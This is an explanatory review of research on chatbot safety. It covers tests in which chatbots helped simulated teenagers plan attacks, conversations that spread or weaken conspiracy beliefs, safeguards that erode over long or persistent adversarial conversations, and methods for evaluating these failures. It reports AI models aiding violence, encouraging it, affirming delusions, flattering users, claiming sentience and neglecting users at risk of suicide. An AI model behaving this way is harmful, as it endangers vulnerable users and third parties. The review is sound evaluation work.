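Of the 216 high-risk replies from all ten chatbots, 56% introduced or affirmed a conspiracy theory. Dukić and colleagues report that no chatbot directly encouraged violence and that even Arya argued strongly against it, although some replies did not challenge violent ideas.

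### Practical help with violence

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a test it had run with CNN of whether chatbots would help users plan violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys interested in committing violence and put 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, to ten chatbots.

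On average, the chatbots helped about three quarters of the time and discouraged violence in only 12% of cases. According to Security Management, Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies.

In one conversation, the supposed boy told Meta AI that women were manipulative and stupid and asked how to punish them. He then asked for a map of a particular school and where he could buy a gun nearby. Each of the last two requests might be innocent by itself, and a search engine would answer both, but they became alarming only because of what he had already said.

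Most of these chatbots answered such requests without using the conversation history, an advantage they have over a search engine. The user gets roughly what a search engine would have provided, so this failure doesn't show that conversation makes an attacker more capable. Character.AI, however, actively encouraged violence in seven cases, which a list of search results would not do.

OpenAI called the test's methods "flawed and misleading", and Google said the researchers had tested an older model. Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test had no comparison group that used a search engine, so it measured the chatbots' willingness to help but not uplift.

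The CCDH and ISD tests had seven chatbots in common, though not necessarily the same versions. Claude was the safest of the seven in both tests, but the results for ChatGPT differed sharply. It gave practical help in 61% of CCDH's cases and produced no high-risk replies in ISD's test. These results are compatible because a chatbot can argue against a user's prejudices and still provide practical help, such as a map. Making a chatbot less likely to spread extremist beliefs therefore does not necessarily make it less useful to an extremist.

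### Conversations that weaken extreme beliefs

Private conversation with a chatbot can also move people away from extreme beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later. In a later study, *Just the Facts*, they attributed the change mainly to the evidence the model supplied.

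These dialogues resembled the closed loop that ISD describes. Each participant talked alone with a model that tailored its arguments to their beliefs, but the model argued against those beliefs. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the chatbot argues for, since privacy and adaptation do not radicalise people by themselves.

Costello and colleagues later tested whether a chatbot could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. They chose people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. A version without safeguards increased belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against it, and the ordinary version had very similar effects. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much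 worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

In that experiment, the researchers told the model which side to take. A sycophantic chatbot instead agrees with the user, so a person who already believes a conspiracy theory is the least likely to hear a good argument against it. But in the ISD test, mainstream chatbots clearly challenged or redirected the user in about 55% of replies and uncritically affirmed the user's view in about 20%.

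Dukić and colleagues found that Claude was the only chatbot they tested that consistently calmed conversations, in part because it recognised extremist themes that built up over several messages. In one exchange it identified the path the user was on, suggested more constructive responses and encouraged them to talk to someone they trusted.

Dukić and colleagues suggest supervised trials of chatbots in programmes that try to draw people away from extremism. They also doubt that refusing to talk is always the safest course, since a banned user can go elsewhere, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did by opening a second account. However, the people who talked to Claude were analysts playing a part, so a good reply in a transcript does not show that a real extremist would have listened or stayed in the conversation.

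The conspiracy experiments offer stronger evidence because they measured what real people believed. But Varga cites research showing that the overwhelming majority of people with radical views never act on them, so a conversation that makes a thousand people more suspicious of the government may produce no attackers. Weakening someone's belief in a conspiracy theory may also not stop them if they already have a weapon.

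A study would need to compare a chatbot with an article that makes the same claims to estimate how many times as effective the chatbot is at promoting conspiracy beliefs. Conspiracy theories spread widely through books and videos before chatbots existed, so fixed content could also be persuasive.

### What the cases can show without a comparison group

A list of attackers who used chatbots will grow even if chatbots have no effect, because so many people use them. Suppose half of young adults use a chatbot every week and investigators examine the phones of 20 young attackers. They should expect to find about ten with recent chat histories. Finding 15 would suggest a link, but people who are planning something have more to look up, so the planning could explain the higher number.

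The list also omits anyone whom a chatbot talked out of violence. If chatbots tipped five people into attacks and dissuaded ten others, the public would hear about the five, while the only record of the ten would be in their chat histories. Chail's case is unusual because the court record includes the chatbot's discouragement as well as its encouragement. That record exists only because he got as far as the castle and then gave himself up.

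A single case can still show that a chatbot encouraged a person who had announced a plan to kill, as Replika did, or that a company noticed a danger and did not report it. Dates can also rule out an explanation. Chail's plan was already months old when he created Sarai, so the chatbot could not have inspired it. And where an attacker asked only for facts that were easy to find, a case can suggest that the chatbot replaced a search engine without adding much.

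None of this shows how likely the attack was to happen anyway. Better evidence might come from comparing attackers with people who alarmed a chatbot company but never attacked anyone. Researchers with access to the logs could match each attacker with several such people of similar age who had made similar threats. They could then check whether the attackers had longer conversations or got more agreement from the chatbot, and whether that agreement came before or after their plans took shape. The matching would be imperfect, and there are still too few attackers for a precise answer.

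## How safeguards change as a conversation lengthens

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI systems respond to people at risk, reports that Anthropic has described similar difficulties.

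This kind of weakening would be a danger specific to conversation, since a leaflet does not become less safe the longer someone reads it. But OpenAI gave no figures, and its example has two possible explanations. The chatbot may become more likely to fail as the conversation goes on, or it may have the same small chance of failing in every turn and eventually fail.

### More chances to fail or a higher failure rate

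A long conversation is more likely than a short one to include an unsafe reply, even if the safeguards stay equally reliable throughout. If a chatbot has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe reply in each turn, however long the conversation has lasted, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). A transcript with a good reply in the first turn and a bad one in the fortieth is therefore not enough to show that the safeguards weakened.

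The failure rate may also change from turn to turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how models abandon correct answers under pressure, treats this as a problem of survival, like the time until a machine breaks down. If r₁ is the chance of failing in the first turn, r₂ the chance of failing in the second after a safe first turn, and so on, then:

chance of at least one failure in n turns = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

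If the failure rate per turn climbed steadily from 2% to 6% over 50 turns, the chance of at least one failure would be about 87%. But a climb from 1% to 3% would give 64%, the same as a constant 2%. Researchers therefore need the failure rate at each turn to tell whether safeguards weakened, because the share of conversations that contain a failure cannot show this.

If the rate per turn is constant, 50 one-turn conversations carry the same 64% risk as one 50-turn conversation. The extra risk then comes from using the chatbot more, and the conversation history adds to it only if it raises the rate. Both the amount of use and the history matter in practice, because a distressed person is far more likely to have one long conversation than 50 short ones.

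The more useful measure depends on the harm. An attacker may need only one reply with dangerous instructions, so the chance of at least one failure matters most. A delusion probably depends more on how often the chatbot affirms it, so the failure rate is more informative.

The 64% figure also assumes that failures in different turns are independent. If one conversation in 50 failed in every turn and the rest stayed safe, the rate would still be 2% per turn, but only 2% of conversations would contain a failure.

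In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 scenarios they wrote, in which a seriously ill user plans to treat themselves and asks for advice about medication over three turns. They counted a reply as unsafe if it gave the user something to act on, such as a drug or a dose. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% in the first turn, 63.0% in the second and 53.1% in the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. If unsafe replies in different turns had been unrelated, 87% of conversations would have contained at least one, so the unsafe replies were concentrated in some of the conversations.

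The number of failed conversations can grow even as new failures become rarer. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 53.7% had their first unsafe reply in the second turn. Of the 1,350 that still had none, 16.6% had their first in the third turn. The rate probably fell because the conversations most likely to fail had already done so.

The jump between the first and second turns does not prove that a longer history weakens safeguards, because the user's second message differed from the first. Jamil and Schmitt did not test the second message on its own, and a model with no history might also have answered it unsafely.

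New failures do not always become rarer as a conversation lengthens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested self-restraint with a game in which models had to keep choosing to wait instead of eating. GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few minutes of simulated time, while Llama 3.1 8B's failures peaked early and again near the end. The game tested self-restraint rather than safety, but the results are a reason not to assume that every model follows the same curve.

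### Real conversations replayed to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the conversation history changes the failure rate. It used excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' transcripts, which were part of the chat logs of delusional spirals described earlier. A newer model read an excerpt up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which a model judge scored. The next test returned to the original transcript, so the newer model's replies could not alter the conversation.

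The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, placing older messages from the same conversation before the excerpt. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is a rate per reply, so having more chances to fail cannot explain the rise.

The researchers also estimated how much each additional 100 messages changed five kinds of behaviour.

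| Behaviour of GPT-5.4 | Change per 100 earlier messages |
|---|---|
| Expressing friendship, romantic interest or a unique bond | About +6 percentage points |
| Endorsing delusions, claiming to be sentient and similar | About +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | About −4 points |
| Sycophancy | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | Indistinguishable from zero |

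A longer conversation history made GPT-5.4 more intimate and less protective, but not detectably more flattering or more willing to help with harm. It became less protective mainly by leaving out things it should have said. In the original excerpts, it facilitated violence in 0.7% of replies and self-harm in none.

The user's words were fixed, so the conversation history alone changed the model's behaviour. Most other tests of long conversations cannot isolate this effect because the user's messages change too, as they did in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test.

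The size of the effect is less certain. The longer test included only excerpts with at least 350 messages before them, so the 30.0% and 41.1% are not based on exactly the same excerpts. The excerpts used to score whether the models discouraged self-harm came from just six users. The tests also left out memory features and accessed the models through a programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test chatbots through the apps people use.

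The choice of model mattered more than the length of the conversation history. GPT-5.4 with 350 extra messages was still considerably safer than GPT-4o with none, which failed to discourage self-harm in 70% of replies in the original excerpts.

### A user who keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) simulated users who, unlike the people in those transcripts, were trying to get around safeguards. They tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

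Salmani and Lewis measure length by "depth", which counts both sides' messages, so depth 101 is the chatbot's 51st reply. For the first six replies, they generated two alternatives for every message and scored every branch of the resulting tree. The number of branches doubles with each message, so for longer conversations they followed a sample of 2,500 for each model and request.

| Share of replies labelled safe | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
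|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each of these rates also applies to only one point in the conversation. The chance that a user receives at least one unsafe reply among the 51 must be at least as high as the failure rate for the last reply, which ranged from 56% to 85%.

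Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell by about 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 points over the next 45 replies. A six-turn conversation would therefore have revealed roughly 70% of the total decline, though the comparison is approximate because the two parts of the experiment sampled conversations differently.

As the conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the user's messages safe while the chatbot's replies continued to deteriorate, so more extreme messages do not seem to fully explain the failures. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions were still influencing the chatbot. They also warn that a mild message can pursue a harmful aim indirectly, so the user may have become subtler rather than less demanding.

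The study is a small demonstration that covers only two requests and no leading commercial model. Other judges might have set a different threshold, particularly for medical information, and the increasingly hostile conversation may have influenced the classifier's labels. The simulated user was also only as skilled as the model it was testing. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline, because the number of turns, the user's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies all changed together.

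### Why history might weaken safeguards

One proposed cause is that developers train models to be safe mainly on short exchanges. The training may include many examples of refusing a harmful request in an opening message but few of refusing one after 200 messages. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) offers some support. It trained two small models on dialogues of several turns, and both stayed safe for longer than the original models in conversations of up to ten turns. However, they had also received more safety training than the originals, which might have helped regardless of the length of the examples.

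Another possibility is that a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. If those replies accepted the user's premises, the conversation history makes another accepting reply a natural continuation. Two results described earlier fit this explanation. Aquilina and colleagues linked failures to accumulated acceptance of the user's premises, and Weilnhammer and colleagues showed experimentally that replacing one concerning reply made later ones safer.

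Consistency is probably not the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues adjusted statistically for how many of the chatbot's earlier replies already showed the behaviour they were measuring, and the table above shows the effects of length that remained. The adjustment was fairly crude, since earlier replies can influence a model in ways that this count would miss, but the remaining effects suggest that length itself or the user's own messages also matter.

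Early warning signs may also have less influence on the model's replies as a conversation grows. A user who mentions a suicide attempt in the third message may ask an ambiguous question in the 300th, when the earlier message is a tiny part of what the model reads. The original ChatGPT could lose that message altogether, because it could process only about 3,000 words at a time. Newer models can read far more, but Salmani and Lewis cite evidence that models use information in long texts unevenly. In the replayed transcripts, the researchers kept the most recent 20 messages in place and added 350 older ones, so the recent messages made up only about 5% of the total.

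If dilution is the problem, 350 harmless messages about gardening should weaken a model's response to a suicidal user about as much as 350 messages of shared delusion, whereas they should do little damage if the problem is consistency. Training on short exchanges could make a model vulnerable to both problems.

### When a longer history makes a model safer

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same delusional conversation and found that some became more dangerous as the conversation got longer, while others became safer.

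To create the conversation, a researcher played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot, an early version of GPT-5, encouraged the belief, adopted a name and claimed to be conscious. The five models then answered 12 worrying messages from Lee, such as one about a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. They answered each message with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how risky and how protective it was.

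GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08 over the whole conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history, and its scores did not change significantly.

By contrast, GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, while its safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 and then levelled off. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then slipped to 2.47 with the full history. In a few replies to the full conversation, Claude accepted parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on it.

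The transcripts suggest that GPT-5.2 improved because the longer history gave it more evidence that Lee needed help. With no history, it sometimes took a remark about the simulation as philosophy or metaphor, which is a reasonable reading of a stranger's first message. After 50 turns, the conversation included Lee's strange perceptions and his dependence on the chatbot, and GPT-5.2 cited such details as reasons for him to seek help. It also apologised for earlier replies that had encouraged him, although another model had written them. A model can therefore break with what appears to be its own past behaviour.

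The evidence comes from a single invented conversation and, in nearly every case, one reply to each message. The raters knew how much of the conversation history a model had seen, which could have influenced their scores. The length of the conversation and the severity of Lee's condition also increased together. The experiment shows how each model handles a crisis that another chatbot helped to create, but the conversation might never have reached that point with GPT-5.2.

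GPT-5.2 improved with more history, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, got worse in the replayed transcripts. This may be partly because the two studies started from different points. Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none at all, and GPT-5.2 made its gains within the first 50 turns. Moore and colleagues began with excerpts of up to 20 messages, which may already have revealed that the user was unwell, and then added hundreds more. A model might improve while it is learning about the user and get worse once further messages add little except length. Claude's scores fit that pattern, but no study here has followed one model over the whole range with the same conversation.

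Another experiment confirms how much models differ. In late 2025, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, written as if by a man becoming psychotic over 30 days (*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 treated the situation as a possible mental health problem by the sixth day, and did so consistently from about the tenth. Six other models, including GPT-4o, first did so at the end of the third week or in the fourth. Four never did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

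Most of these models became more alert over the month, though the man's messages also became more obviously disturbed. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days could easily differ in another attempt. Still, the results count against a general rule that safeguards fade with time. The four models that never recognised the crisis did not respond appropriately even at the start.

### Withdrawing from a user at risk

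A chatbot can also become less helpful to someone in danger without writing anything harmful. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users revealed more signs of risk.

The researchers recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations of seven turns. Each message introduced one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, in an order that varied between clients. The participants put the messages into their own words and rated 829 of the model's replies on points such as whether they named the danger, showed concern, suggested a source of help and invited the person to say more. The model often failed to acknowledge the risk the user had just described.

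This failure differs from the ones OpenAI described. A test that looks only for harmful content would miss it, because a reply that offers a hotline number and closes the subject contains nothing dangerous. But a person who has just disclosed a suicide attempt may feel dismissed by such a reply and be less willing to tell anyone else. Judd and colleagues cite research finding that asking about suicide does not put the idea into people's heads and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

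The experiment cannot show whether the length of the conversation caused the withdrawal, because every turn also added a risk factor and the model may have been reacting to the growing danger. The researchers tested only one model, and the therapists who played clients may write differently from people in crisis.

Other models also differ in whether they advise the user to step back from the chatbot. In the 30-day test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so every day from the third onward, which Sterna and colleagues consider too early. The two versions of GPT-5.1 eventually recognised the crisis but never gave this advice, and presented themselves as a source of support. A user could be harmed by losing the conversation too soon or by depending on it for too long, and the study did not measure which response helps real people more.

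### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes new training that teaches ChatGPT to recognise danger that emerges gradually. It also introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

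The summaries address an extreme form of dilution, in which the warning sign appears in an earlier conversation. On Monday, someone might describe a plan to hurt a classmate, then on Thursday start a new conversation with an ordinary-sounding question about the school's timetable. If ChatGPT has no record of the first conversation, it has no reason to be cautious in the second. A one-line note about the plan can restore the warning without the model rereading every earlier conversation.

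OpenAI reports the following improvements in how often its models gave the intended safe response.

| Internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | +50% | +16% |
| Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | +39% | +52% |

The company does not give the rates before or after the changes, so the improvements are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been no higher than about 67% before a 50% improvement. The model therefore failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm tests before the changes.

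OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The results measure improvement in conversations that are already long, not how the updated models' failure rate changes from the first turn to the last. A model could improve by 50% in long conversations and still perform worse in them than in short ones. The results also combine the effects of the new training and the summaries.

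A mistaken summary could also affect a user's later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that the summaries did not meaningfully change which responses users preferred in everyday chats.

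## What single-turn safety tests measure and what multi-turn tests add

Ibrahim and colleagues cite reviews which found that most safety tests of language models score single replies to prompts written by researchers. Some models become less safe as a conversation lengthens, so a good result on a single-turn test could give false reassurance. Single-turn tests still find many problems, and they cost much less than the alternatives.

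### A single-turn test step by step

Researchers begin with a set of prompts. For its test on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic writes three kinds of prompts. Some signal clear danger, such as a person in crisis asking for details of a method. Some are harmless, such as a question about suicide prevention research, and some are ambiguous, such as a request for fiction. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

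In a single-turn test, the model answers each prompt in a new conversation, so nothing carries over from the last one. A human or model judge then checks each reply against written criteria, and the researchers calculate the share that fail. If 30 of 1,000 replies fail, the failure rate is 3%, and the true rate for similar prompts is probably between 2% and 4%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, used this procedure to test thirteen open models on 715 messages from fictional Chinese teenagers, each with a short background. A model judge scored the replies from −2, for clearly helping with something dangerous, to +2, for a safe and useful answer. Fifteen of the messages concerned meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults in person. Of the replies to these messages, 79% scored below zero, and every model scored below zero on at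 least nine of the fifteen, so a single turn was enough to find this weakness.

A fixed set of prompts also makes it easy to compare models or settings. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages that might lead a chatbot to flatter the user, pretend to be human or encourage dependence. xAI's Grok 3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before it replied left its failure rate at about 31%. Such a small difference would be hard to measure in free conversation, because every run goes differently.

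Single-turn tests work well for information that is dangerous in itself, because a judge can recognise workable instructions for a weapon without reading anything else. But passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can start giving unsafe replies later in the conversation. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models whose first replies to a request about weapons were all safe, so a single-turn test would have recorded no failures. By the 51st turn, more than half of the models' replies were unsafe.

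### Harms that one reply cannot reveal

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two kinds of harm that a single-turn test can miss. Compositional harm comes from a pattern repeated over a conversation, even though each reply looks acceptable on its own. An example is the chatbot described earlier that keeps reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Emergent harm appears only after several turns. The paper cites research in which models expressed emotions or claimed a relationship with the user mostly in later replies.

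A judge can find an emergent harm by scoring the later replies one at a time. But the judge has to read the whole conversation to find a compositional harm, because no single reply is wrong. A multi-turn test that scores each reply separately could still miss a compositional harm.

Two further criticisms in the paper have little to do with the number of turns. One is that standard prompts assume a single kind of user, although models adapt to whoever they appear to be talking to. A model may be more willing to answer a dangerous question depending on who seems to be asking. Researchers can test for this in one turn by changing the description of the user.

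The other criticism is that most tests measure what a model writes rather than how it affects people. A judge can identify manipulative language but cannot tell whether it changed anyone's decision. A test with a hundred turns has the same limitation if no real person takes part.

Ibrahim's team reviewed the field in 2025 and found that most of the few multi-turn tests assumed a malicious user. Ordinary users who might come to harm without seeking it had received much less attention. Several of the tests described below cover such users.

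### How often the two kinds of test disagree

Wang and colleagues also wrote 100 conversations, each with four messages from a fictional teenager. In one, the teenager wants to keep sending paid gifts to a livestreamer to climb a fan leaderboard. In the third message, the teenager reveals having borrowed money from a classmate and secretly taken money from the family. In the last, the teenager mentions only wanting to send more gifts that night. A model that ignored the earlier messages might give general advice about budgeting and miss the debt and the theft.

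The models' rankings on the benchmark's single-message and conversation parts had a correlation of 0.732, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With 13 models, this corresponds to a typical move of two or three places. InternLM2.5-20B fell from first on single messages to third on conversations, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

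Some of this movement may come from the scenarios rather than the conversation. The two parts used different scenarios, and the second had only 100, so a model could change rank because it handled particular topics badly. A cleaner comparison would give each model the fourth message alone, and then the same message with the conversation that led to it.

Huang and colleagues found almost the same correlation when they used real conversations. They searched WildChat, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, and found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one broke a rule. They tested fifteen models on both these conversations and the opening messages, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73.

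Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 moved the most, falling from fifth and sixth place on opening messages to 11th and 14th in conversations. They flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in conversations. Someone who used the single-turn ranking to choose a chatbot for lonely users would have overrated both.

Rankings would also differ somewhat between two sets of single messages. About a third of the benchmark's opening messages came directly from WildChat, and language models had rewritten the rest. Models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.92. The comparison with 0.73 is rough, because the two figures use different measures of correlation and different numbers of models, but it suggests that moving to conversations changed the results more than swapping one set of opening messages for another.

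A high correlation also doesn't show how often models fail. If every model failed three times as often in conversation as on single messages, the two rankings would match perfectly, but the single-turn rate would greatly underestimate failures in conversation. In the EUDAIMONIA study, all 15 models broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of single messages. Grok 4.7 did so in 39% of conversations and 32% of single messages.

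A conversation offers more chances to fail, so this difference does not show that later replies are riskier. The researchers selected the 229 conversations because the original chatbot's first reply was acceptable, so a test of that reply alone would have missed the problem in every one. The sample therefore does not show how often single-turn tests miss a problem in ordinary use.

Single-turn tests can also reveal a decline that multi-turn tests miss. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as the earlier Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. A company that had replaced its single-turn tests with multi-turn ones might have missed the change.

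### Replaying a fixed history

The easiest way to add turns is to replay an existing conversation and have a model write the next reply, as in the DelusionEval study described earlier. Huang and colleagues tested their 229 conversations the same way.

A replay gives every model the same user and the same history, so any difference between their replies must come from the models or from chance. Researchers can also measure the effect of length by extending the history while keeping the last messages fixed. The user's words can come from real people, so researchers don't have to invent a believable person.

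The disadvantage of replaying a conversation is that the earlier responses came from another chatbot. As with the conversation about Lee, the test therefore shows how a model handles a crisis but not whether the model would have prevented it.

Inherited replies may also distort the results. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 flattered users more in the replayed conversations, possibly because they were matching the style of the earlier ChatGPT replies. If so, they might flatter users less in conversations where they wrote all the replies.

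Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing only the user's messages. Every model received the same four messages in the same order, along with its own earlier replies. However, the scripted teenager cannot react to those replies. If a model asks whether a parent knows about the debt, the next message will not answer the question. The researchers acknowledge that such exchanges can become incoherent.

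Real histories are also hard to obtain, because companies hold most of them and have good reasons to protect their users' privacy. Public collections such as WildChat include only people who chose to share their chats. Publishing a history also creates a problem, because developers can then train their models on it. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept the 229 conversations private. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest failure rates on both sets, so their good results did not come only from having seen the public messages.

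### Conversing with a simulated user

A simulated user can react to what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot's replies can make the conversation better or worse. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test of this kind for suicide risk. Spring Health, which developed the test, sells mental health care, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge the safety of chatbots. The company has published the code, so others can inspect and repeat the test.

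VERA-MH uses 100 fictional people. Thirty have a high risk of suicide, thirty a medium risk, thirty a low risk and ten no risk. They also differ in features such as age, isolation and how openly they talk about their feelings. A language model plays each person in two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot being tested. A model judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, stayed supportive and respected the limits of what an AI should do.

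*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues) compared the judge with clinicians on an earlier version of the test. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 when GPT-4o was the judge, and between 0.77 and 0.82 for three other judges.

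Clinicians found that the chatbot had dangerously missed signs of risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. But in 144, they saw a high potential for harm because it had never established whether the person was suicidal or currently safe. After a single reply, it would be hard to know whether the chatbot was about to ask, but these conversations ran for up to 20 turns, so it had plenty of opportunity.

Overall agreement was good, but the four judges still missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 ratings that the clinicians' majority view identified as having a high potential for harm. The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, since they disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, most often because one saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. All six worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the criteria, which may have raised their agreement. The study's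 authors were all employees and shareholders of the company.

The simulated users were less convincing than the judges. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians rated the realism of their symptoms and circumstances at 3.4 on average and the realism of their writing at 2.9. Some repeated themselves. The researchers had instructed some to hide their distress and others to be open about it, but clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. People who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise, so if they are missing from the simulation, a chatbot may look safer than it is.

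The developers have since reduced the repetition and tried to make the simulated users write more like real ones. Early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues still warn that nobody has a clear standard for judging realism. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people may write to a chatbot differently.

A full run of 200 conversations costs about $220 per chatbot, or just over a dollar per conversation. That is far more than a single reply costs, but cheap enough to repeat with every new model. The cost is low because a model judges the conversations. A similar check by humans would require three clinicians to read all 200.

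Other tests raise the same doubts about judges. A person who checked 150 of the judge's scores in the Chinese benchmark disagreed with 40 of them, and the judge had been harsher in 38 of those. Huang and colleagues found that replacing their judge with a model from another company barely changed the ranking of the chatbots. These results suggest that a judge can reliably rank chatbots by safety and still be wrong about how often each one fails.

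Researchers are extending the method to other harms. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe a test in development that simulates users vulnerable to violent extremism. People who have worked with former extremists review the scenarios, and human experts check the model judge. These checks should help with realism, which is even harder to judge here than with suicide risk because few people have seen such conversations.

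### Trials with real people

Only a trial with real people, such as the persuasion experiments or the laboratory trials of biology novices, can measure whether a chatbot changes what people believe, feel or do. It is also the only one of these designs that can produce a multiplier.

Trials are expensive and slow. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, enough to run VERA-MH more than 8,000 times. By the time the results appear, the company may have replaced the model. As described earlier, trials also easily miss rare harms, and some harms are unethical to test.

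Observational studies are a partial substitute. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a study that analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and repeatedly surveyed some of the users. This design captures real behaviour on a large scale, but it cannot separate the chatbot's effects on people from their reasons for using it.

The paper also proposes using trials to make cheaper tests more meaningful. Suppose a trial showed that people become more confident in a mistaken hunch when a chatbot agrees with it in most of its replies. Researchers could then test later models by counting how often the models agree with mistaken hunches, without recruiting new participants. They would have to repeat the trial occasionally, because a newer model might have the same effect on people in other ways, such as by asking leading questions.

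### Testing the model or the product

Automated tests usually reach a model through the company's interface for software developers. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two routes. A language model played users with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas, and held 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Half were through the developer interface and half through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied each message across by hand.

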